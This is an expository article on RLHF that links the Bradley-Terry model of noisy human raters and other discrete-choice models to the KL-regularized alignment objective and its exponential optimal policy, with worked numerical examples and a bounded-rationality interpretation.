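# Bounded rationality models of human raters and KL-regularized alignment objectives

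## How do human comparisons become a KL-regularized training objective?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, usually paid contractors, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A statistical model converts their choices into a numerical score for each answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and have applied it to language models since 2019.

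Both the raters and the finished model sometimes choose an answer that isn't the best. A rater who slightly prefers one answer will sometimes mark the other, and the model draws its answers at random from a distribution that includes mediocre ones. Economists and psychologists study this kind of imperfect choice as bounded rationality. RLHF uses one of their mathematical models, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, to describe the raters. The formula for the trained language model has nearly the same form.

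### The pipeline

Given a prompt $x$, a language model produces an answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning researchers call this probability distribution over answers a policy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the usual three-stage method. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last stage, which involved no humans, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal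 policy optimization) adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

Comparisons have advantages over asking people to write answers or grade them one at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judging two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found during initial trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained numerical grades.

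Liu and colleagues take a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the person preferred this answer. The label for this pair records which answer the person preferred, but not why or by how much.

Such labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or near-ties and some from real differences in taste, and an agreement rate cannot separate the two. Whatever the cause, a model of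 the data has to allow for raters sometimes choosing the worse answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model does this by giving every answer a score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and making the choice depend on the difference between two scores. Leaving out the prompt, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

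The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the choices, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Put differently, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that the better answer wins. (Other models of noisy choice use other curves or other assumptions about where the noise comes from.)

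Nobody observes the scores, so the developer has to infer them. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The reward model's training minimizes

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)\big],$$

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the average. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the comparison adds 2.13. With plenty of data the loss is lowest when predicted and observed frequencies match, so if raters choose one answer over another 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1.

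In practice, the reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all these pairs together made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. The team instead kept each prompt's pairs in one batch.

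Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the choice probabilities. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. OpenAI set it so that the answers written by contractors had an average score of 0.

The learned reward $r$ is also not quite the same thing as what an answer is worth to the rater. Call that worth the true utility $u$, and let the rater precision $\lambda$ measure how strongly a difference in utility sways the choice:

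$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the rater picks either response with equal probability, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the errors vanish. Comparing this with the first formula shows that a perfect fit gives $r = \lambda u$ plus a constant, so reward equals utility, up to that constant, only when $\lambda = 1$.

### Why training includes a penalty

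The policy with the highest average reward gives the single top-scoring answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the result as a collapse in which answers that a minority of raters prefer disappear. This policy is also fragile, because the reward model may have misjudged the top-scoring answer.

The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

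$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It averages over the new policy's answers, so it is large when the policy often gives answers that were rare under the reference, and infinite if the policy gives one that the reference never would. The weight $\tau$ sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalized. Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for this weight, but most papers write $\beta$, which can cause confusion because some authors use $\beta$ for the precision of a noisy chooser.

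Ziegler and colleagues set the weight at 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. In other experiments they adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a target, such as 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That is a large divergence. A policy would reach it by keeping only the best one in 22,000 of the reference policy's answers, without changing their relative proportions.

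Researchers most often justify the KL penalty on the grounds that the reward model is reliable only near its training data. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved answers from the imitation-trained model, so the scores of very different answers are extrapolations. Raheja and Pochhi write that as a policy moves away from its reference, the learned reward typically keeps rising, while true quality rises for a while and then falls. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a game between two policies but keeps the penalty for the same reason.

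The KL term also helps preserve language quality. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without that constraint, maximizing the cheerfulness score would produce incoherent text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes the reference policy as both a language prior and a limit on how far training can move the model.

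A newer argument for the KL penalty is that it may limit forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey by Liu and colleagues, reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the initial model ($R^2 = 0.96$). This supports the penalty only indirectly, because the experiments compared training methods that drift by different amounts, and the smaller drift came from training on the model's own answers rather than from a penalty.

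The penalty does not correct the raters' own mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers, trained with the penalty, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned the raters' flawed preferences.

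Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) write in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent methods drop the KL penalty to allow larger changes where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. They add that without the penalty the objective has no non-degenerate optimum. For agents that work through long tasks, Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, keeps the penalty but measures the divergence from whichever earlier copy of the model generated the training data, so the reference changes during training.

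### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and a short one. Take one prompt at a time and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \tau \log Z$. Now put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

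$$J(\pi) = \tau \log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Zhang states the result in this form, and Ziegler and colleagues already used the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2019.

The optimal policy is thus the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$ and the total rescaled to 1. An answer with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Matrenok and colleagues also note that the reward and the penalty weight enter only through their ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$, so a value such as 0.1 means little until one knows the scale of the rewards. (Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have variance 1.)

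In practice, training only approximates this policy. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward attainable at each level of divergence. Their model was well short of it after two million sampled answers, but longer training closed most of the gap.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) substitutes the rearranged expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $\log Z$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. This trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

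### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with true utilities 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst answer is the most common. Raters have precision $\lambda = 1$. They prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C also 73%, and A to C 88%. Given enough comparisons the reward model recovers the gaps exactly, and one can set $r = u$. With $\tau = 1$ the optimal policy follows by multiplication:

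| Answer | Reward $r$ | Reference probability | $e^{r/\tau}$ | Product | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The products add up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing by it gives the last column. Average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35, and the divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always answered A would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. That is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged, which scores 0.70.

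The penalty weight $\tau$ controls how close the trained policy stays to the reference. At $\tau = 10$ the trained policy is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.46), almost the same as the reference. At $\tau = 0.1$ the trained policy gives answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

### The same exponential twice

The rater prefers A to B at odds of about 73 to 27, or $e$ (2.72) to 1. The trained policy's odds are 0.53 to 0.29, about 1.81 to 1. They are lower because the policy started from a reference that favored B by three to two, and dividing out those starting odds gives 2.72 again. If the reference had given A and B equal probability, the policy would have favored A at the same odds as the rater.

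*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) connects the two steps of the pipeline to two classical accounts of why a person might choose differently on different occasions. In the first, a random disturbance shifts the value of each option before the person picks the best. In the second, the person deliberately spreads the choice over several options because concentrating it on one carries a penalty. The first account can yield the Bradley-Terry formula. The second yields the trained policy when the penalty is KL divergence.

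However, the derivation of $\pi^*$ does not use the Bradley-Terry model. It holds for any reward, including a hand-written one, because the exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. The exponential describes unwanted errors in the rater's choices, but in the policy it describes randomness that the developer added deliberately as a precaution. It is not obvious why both should follow the same formula, or whether the rater and the policy are noisy in the same sense.

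## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about raters that other choice models do not?

Models of noisy choice differ mainly in where the noise comes from and how large it is for different options. Bradley-Terry makes the simplest assumption in nearly every case. Some of these assumptions barely matter when people compare two answers at a time, but others can distort the learned rewards.

### From handwriting specimens to discrete choice

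In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, asked why someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting twice may give two different verdicts. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the typical impressions that two specimens make, $s$ and $s'$ the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. Thurstone's law is then

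$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\left(\frac{u - u'}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2 - 2\rho s s'}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment has too many unknowns to solve if every pair has its own correlation, because each new comparison then adds an unknown along with an observation. Thurstone therefore worked through five cases with more and more assumptions. The last case gives every specimen the same spread and sets the correlation to zero, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". Bradley-Terry makes the same two simplifications.

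The logistic curve has a separate origin. Ernst Zermelo published the model in a 1928 paper on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* gives its main applications as food technology, marketing research and sport. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a more general rule without any account of fluctuating impressions, by assuming that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight $v(y)$, and that a person chooses it with probability $v(y)$ divided by the sum of all the weights. With two options and $v = e^{\lambda u}$, Luce's rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

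The economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's rule with Thurstone's fluctuations in work that appeared in 1974. His later survey, McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the exact condition. If the noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution, they produce Luce's rule if and only if that distribution is the Gumbel distribution. (The survey calls it the Weibull, a name that now usually belongs to a different distribution.)

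### Deriving the two curves

In a random utility model, a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Here the noise on answer $y$ is $g(y)/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a more precise rater. Each $g(y)$ follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, and falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Multiplying every total by $\lambda$ doesn't change which one is highest, so the rater picks the answer with the largest $\lambda u(y) + g(y)$, where $u(y)$ is the utility of answer $y$.

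Suppose that the noise on answer $y$ happens to be $t$. A rival $k$ loses to $y$ if $g(k)$ is below $t + \lambda(u(y) - u(k))$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-t}e^{\lambda(u(k)-u(y))})$. The noise terms are independent, so one can multiply these probabilities over all the rivals. Averaging over $t$, whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

$$P(y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t} \exp\left(-A e^{-t}\right) dt, \qquad A = \sum_k e^{\lambda(u(k) - u(y))}.$$

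The sum includes $y$ itself, which contributes 1. Substituting $z = e^{-t}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Az}\,dz = 1/A$, and so

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(y)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u(k)}}.$$

This is the logit rule. With only two answers it reduces to $\sigma(\lambda(u - u'))$, the Bradley-Terry formula.

The probit model instead assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent across answers and with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two such terms is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so the rater prefers $y$ with probability $\Phi((u-u')/(s\sqrt{2}))$. At $\lambda = 1$ the difference between two Gumbel terms has a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81. The table uses the same value for the Gaussian difference so that the two curves are compared on the same scale.

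| Utility gap | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

At small gaps the logit and probit curves are about 2 percentage points apart, a difference that would take well over a thousand judgments of a single pair to detect. But at a gap of 6, the worse answer wins about once in 400 comparisons under logit and once in 2,100 under probit, so a careless label on a lopsided pair has more influence on a probit fit.

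The choice between them had little to do with evidence about people. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) report in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* that logit prevailed because it was easier to compute and because samples of the time rarely showed a difference. Other link functions (the curves that turn a utility gap into a probability) differ more. McFadden lists one that comes from Cauchy noise, which often produces extreme values. If this curve has the same slope at zero as the logistic, raters prefer the worse answer about 10% of the time at a utility gap of 4.

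Even a perfect logistic fit to pairs would not show that the noise is Gumbel. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that other distributions give the same curve for pairs, and that only the Gumbel distribution gives Luce's rule for triples. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives a reason to use the logistic curve that doesn't depend on psychology: if how often each item wins on average is fixed, Bradley-Terry maximizes the total entropy of the pairwise outcomes. In that sense it adds the least structure beyond those averages.

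### Quantal response without a particular curve

Much of what people want from a model of noisy choice doesn't require a particular noise distribution. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, set out four axioms for a function that turns the utilities of the options into choice probabilities:

- Interiority: every option has a positive probability.
- Continuity: the probabilities are continuous and differentiable in the utilities, so small changes in utility never cause jumps.
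- Responsiveness: raising an option's utility, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- Monotonicity: an option with higher utility has a higher probability than one with lower utility.

The logit rule satisfies all four conditions for any finite $\lambda$ above zero. Its exponentials are positive and smooth, so its choice probabilities are too. The derivative of $P(y)$ with respect to $u(y)$ is $\lambda P(y)(1 - P(y))$, which is positive. The ratio $P(y)/P(y')$ is $e^{\lambda(u(y)-u(y'))}$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $u(y) > u(y')$.

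The family also includes probit with equal spreads and, for positive utilities, a power law in which probability is proportional to $u^{\lambda}$. Unlike logit, the power law depends on the level of the utilities as well as the difference between them. At $\lambda = 1$, the power law gives a 67% chance of picking the better option when the utilities are 1 and 2, but barely more than 50% when they are 101 and 102. Logit gives 73% in both cases. Goeree and colleagues argue that a 25-cent error is unlikely when people decide about pennies but common when they decide about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which the power law fitted better as stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred.

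The axioms do exclude some random utility models. Suppose three options have utilities 1, 2 and 3, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 10 on the first and 0.01 on the others. The rater chooses the first option about 26% of the time, because noise sometimes raises its utility above 3, but practically never chooses the second, although it is worth more than the first. This example comes from Goeree and colleagues, who put the split between the first and third options closer to even but find the same order. Some restriction on the noise is essential because a random utility model with arbitrary noise can reproduce any choice frequencies, including in games.

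### Where Bradley-Terry is stricter

Bradley-Terry assigns each answer a single score, so for nine answers, eight independent score differences determine all 36 pairwise choice probabilities. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

A rater who weighs several qualities can break this rule. Suppose a rater ranks three answers A > B > C for accuracy, C > A > B for clarity and B > C > A for tone, and in each pair the answer ranked higher on two of the three qualities wins 70% of the time. Then A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

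The model also assumes the same amount of noise for every pair. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two rectangles of equal area.

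Bradley-Terry cannot match these rates. If raters split evenly between two rectangles, the model must give both the same score, so both must lose to the large rectangle equally often. When fitted to the three rates with equal weight, it predicts that the large rectangle wins 78% and 74% of the time, instead of 85% and 67%. It also predicts that the differently shaped rectangle wins 57% of the comparisons that were actually split evenly. That rectangle gets a higher score only because people found it hard to compare with the large one. An answer in an unusual format could gain undeserved reward in the same way.

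Noise can also depend on the individual item. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considered three specimens, A, B and C, whose spreads are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2.25, with a distance in excellence of 1 from A to B and 1.5 from B to C. By his law, observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. Bradley-Terry would therefore score the two distances as equal, though the second is 50% longer.

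The standard reward model also assumes that all raters share one precision $\lambda$. Suppose that everyone agrees that A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, but half of the raters have precision 3 and the other half click at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 75%, because the random clickers choose A only half the time, however large the utility gap. In this example, the model still ranks the answers correctly but gets the distances between their utilities wrong.

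Bradley-Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half of the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This follows because the gaps between options' scores add up. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker requirement than the exact multiplication of odds, but people violate it too.

Strong transitivity can fail when a rater is evenly torn between a short answer and a long one, and a typo in the short answer is then fixed. The rater will almost always prefer the corrected version to the original, so strong transitivity requires them to almost always prefer it to the long answer too. But the typo had little to do with why the short and long answers were hard to compare. He and Natenzon report data with this pattern from an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, in which students chose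 between simple lotteries. The students chose one lottery over a slightly worse version of it 95% of the time. They were evenly split between the worse version and a much riskier lottery, but chose the better version over the riskier one only 78% of the time, where Bradley-Terry requires 95%.

The same failure occurs when animals choose mates. In experiments, female túngara frogs preferred call B to call A 63% of the time, A to C 84%, and B to C only 69%. Multiplying the odds for the first two pairs would give about 90% for the third.

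These cases still satisfy moderate transitivity, which requires the rate at which A beats C to exceed the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal. He and Natenzon prove that this holds exactly when the choice probability is an increasing function of $(u(y)-u(y'))/d(y,y')$, where $d$ is a distance between the two options. Options that differ a lot are then harder to compare, so the same utility gap affects the choice less. The evidence they review shows frequent violations of strong transitivity and only a few of moderate transitivity. None of it concerns text, but long answers differ in more ways than rectangles do, so a constant noise level seems an unlikely default for raters.

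### Several answers at once

With three or more answers on offer, the logit rule also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, state this as the condition that the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities is the same in every set that contains both. Under the logit rule that ratio is $e^{\lambda(u(y)-u(y'))}$, which does not depend on any other option.

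Near-duplicates make this implausible. Suppose raters are evenly split between a poem and an essay, and someone adds a copy of the poem with one word changed. Under the logit rule, each text now gets a third of the choices, so poems rise from half to two thirds. If people are choosing between a poem and an essay, the essay should keep its half and each poem should get a quarter. McFadden gives the same numbers for a pony and two bicycles of different colors. All three pairs in his example split evenly, so Bradley-Terry fits the pairwise data perfectly but still mispredicts the three-way choice.

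The usual fix is to let the noise on similar options be correlated, so that if something makes a person like the first poem more than usual today, it does the same for the second. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a probit model with such correlations, which takes more computation. Carson and colleagues instead kept the noise independent but used the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, which has its long tail on the left. With only two options, this still gives the logistic curve. In their example of five pairs of running shoes with utilities from 0.25 to 2, switching from ordinary Gumbel noise to the mirror image lowers the least attractive pair's share of choices from 7.6% to 3.2% and raises the most attractive pair's share from 43.7% to 52.7%.

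Both repairs fail to explain some patterns, such as the asymmetric dominance effect that Tomlinson and Benson describe, in which adding an inferior option makes its better counterpart more attractive. In a random utility model whose utilities and noise do not depend on the set of options, adding an option cannot raise the share of any existing one. If a share does rise, the set itself has changed how the person values the options.

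How much this matters for RLHF depends on how the developer collects comparisons. When raters see two answers at a time, the data never test independence of irrelevant alternatives. When they pick the best of four, as Ziegler and colleagues' raters did, a near-duplicate in the set can change the scores. Rankings, such as those used for InstructGPT, also produce comparisons that aren't independent of each other. In a random utility model, a rater who ranks nine answers draws one noise term per answer, and all 36 pairs depend on those nine draws. Each pair still follows Bradley-Terry if the noise is Gumbel, but together the pairs carry less information than 36 separate comparisons. They also can never form a cycle, even if the same rater would produce one when judging the pairs separately.

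### Error, mood or disagreement

The derivation of the logit rule does not specify what the random term represents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states the Bradley-Terry result for a population of independent agents, but explains the noise as letting a decision maker respond differently when the same pair comes up again. The mathematics is the same for both interpretations. McFadden pointed out in 1976 that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a series of people who each have a fixed utility function and make one choice.

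Suppose 1,000 people each compare a brief answer with a detailed one, once, and 730 prefer the brief one. Bradley-Terry gives the brief answer a reward about 1 higher, whichever of three explanations is true. The brief answer may be better for everyone, and 270 people misjudged it. Each person's taste may vary with the moment, so that they want detail on 27% of occasions. Or 270 people may always want detail while the other 730 never do.

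The best response depends on why the 270 did not choose the brief answer. If they made a mistake, the model should always give the brief answer. If tastes vary with the moment, it should look for clues in the prompt or ask the user. Without any clues, always giving the brief answer suits the user 73% of the time, while choosing at random in the ratio 73 to 27 suits the user only 61% of the time. If the difference lies between people, the model should learn which kind of user it has. Where that is impossible, always being brief fails the same 270 people every time, while a random mixture spreads the failures across all users but produces more of them. Choosing between these two policies is a question of fairness, which a better estimate of the reward gap cannot settle. The gap also doesn't measure how much the 270 care.

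Asking the same people the same question again would help show whether the differences in their answers lie between people. If they do, everyone repeats the first answer. If the differences come from independent errors or momentary tastes, only 61% do. Comparing raters with one another can't show this, because two different people agree 61% of the time in all three cases. Repeating the question does not separate errors from momentary tastes. That requires information besides the choices, such as a fact the rater can check or a second judgment after time to reflect.

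Thurstone first stated his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups with an additional assumption, which he considered safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he noted that the proportions in his law are of similar judgments, not correct ones, since there may be no objective standard of correctness. The data don't show that a rater's minority choices are errors.

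A person might also spread choices deliberately, to avoid a penalty for concentrating them. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that models of this kind coincide with random utility models when there are two options, but form a strictly larger class when there are more. We therefore again cannot identify the mechanism from pairwise data alone.

### Precision and the unit of utility

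A rater with precision 1 and a utility gap of 2 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, and so does a rater with precision 2 and a gap of 1. Only the product of precision and utility gap, $\lambda(u - u')$, enters the formula, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a careful rater with a mild preference from a careless rater with a strong one.

Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale parameter still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that one should remember this when applying the model in a new setting. If a developer replaces hurried raters with careful ones who have the same values, the reward gaps grow, and the policy will move further from the reference at the same penalty weight.

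Knowing the reward of one reference answer makes the learned reward unique, as Zeng and colleagues note, but its unit still depends on the rater's noise. Thurstone likewise chose the value of one specimen as his origin and its spread as his unit. Separating $\lambda$ from utility requires an outside measure of what the options are worth, such as money payoffs in an experiment, and an assumption about how people value money. Relative precision is easier to find. If two raters have the same utilities, and one prefers an answer 88% of the time where the other prefers it 73% of the time, the first is twice as precise.

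The shape of the utility function is in doubt as well as its unit. Suppose a rater follows the power law with $\lambda = 1$, so that the odds of choosing one answer over another are $u/u'$. These odds equal $e^{\log u - \log u'}$, so Bradley-Terry fits the rater's choices perfectly with a reward of $\log u$ instead of $u$. If three answers have utilities 1, 20 and 100, their rewards are 0, 3.0 and 4.6. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that always gives the middle answer has a higher average reward than one that gives each of the other two half of the time (3.0 against 2.3), but a lower average utility (20 against 50.5).

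## In what sense is a KL-regularized policy a boundedly rational chooser?

A rater may pick the worse answer through carelessness or because tastes vary, whereas a trained policy gives worse answers because the developer penalized it for diverging from the reference policy. Before this penalized objective was used in language models, some researchers proposed it as a model of an agent that lacks the time or computing power to find the best option. Whether that description suits a language model depends on what the penalty represents.

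### The free-energy objective

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent with far too many options to check one by one. Before deliberating, the agent would pick option $y$ with probability $p_0(y)$. Deliberation changes this to $p(y)$, at a cost, and the agent's choice maximizes

$$F(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,U(y) - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

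The first term is expected utility, and the second is a penalty for moving from the prior distribution to the posterior. Physicists call expressions of this form free energies, and $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent keeps its prior, and in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it always picks the best option.

Replacing $p_0$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $U$ with the learned reward $r$, and $\alpha$ with $1/\tau$ turns $F$ into the alignment objective $J$. The optimum is therefore the same $\pi^*$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\tau}$. Because $U$ corresponds to $r$, not the true utility $u$, any errors in the reward model become part of the agent's utility function.

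The logarithm in the cost comes from a simple model of search. An agent draws options at random until it hits a target, so a target with probability 1/20 takes 20 draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require that the cost depend only on this probability, that it rise as the probability falls, and that it add up over stages. For example, narrowing the options to a quarter, and then to a fifth of what remains, must have the same total cost as narrowing them to a twentieth at once. Because the probabilities of the stages multiply while their costs add, the cost must be proportional to $-\log p$. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had derived the same logarithm from physics, where compressing an ideal gas to a fraction $p$ of its volume takes work proportional to $-\log p$.

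### Searching among draws from the reference

An agent can use rejection sampling to choose according to $\pi^*$ without comparing all the options. It draws an answer $y$ from the reference policy and accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\tau}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. In each round, the probability of drawing and accepting $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, so the accepted answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly.

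In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the agent draws A, it always keeps it.

| $\tau$ | Chance of keeping B | Chance of keeping C | Average number of draws | Resulting policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 1.14 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.46 |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 2.65 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% | 4.00 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 |
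| 0.1 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5.00 | over 0.99, under 0.01, under 0.01 |

A patient agent ends up with A almost every time, while an impatient one accepts the first answer it draws. The average number of draws equals $\pi^*(A)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$, which is 0.53/0.2 here, and never exceeds $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) = 5$. If the reference gave A only once in a million answers, choosing A almost every time would take about a million draws.

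The KL divergence is only part of this search effort. At $\tau = 1$, the logarithm of the average number of draws is 0.97, which is the sum of the KL divergence (0.32) and the average amount by which the chosen answer's reward falls short of the maximum, divided by $\tau$ (0.65).

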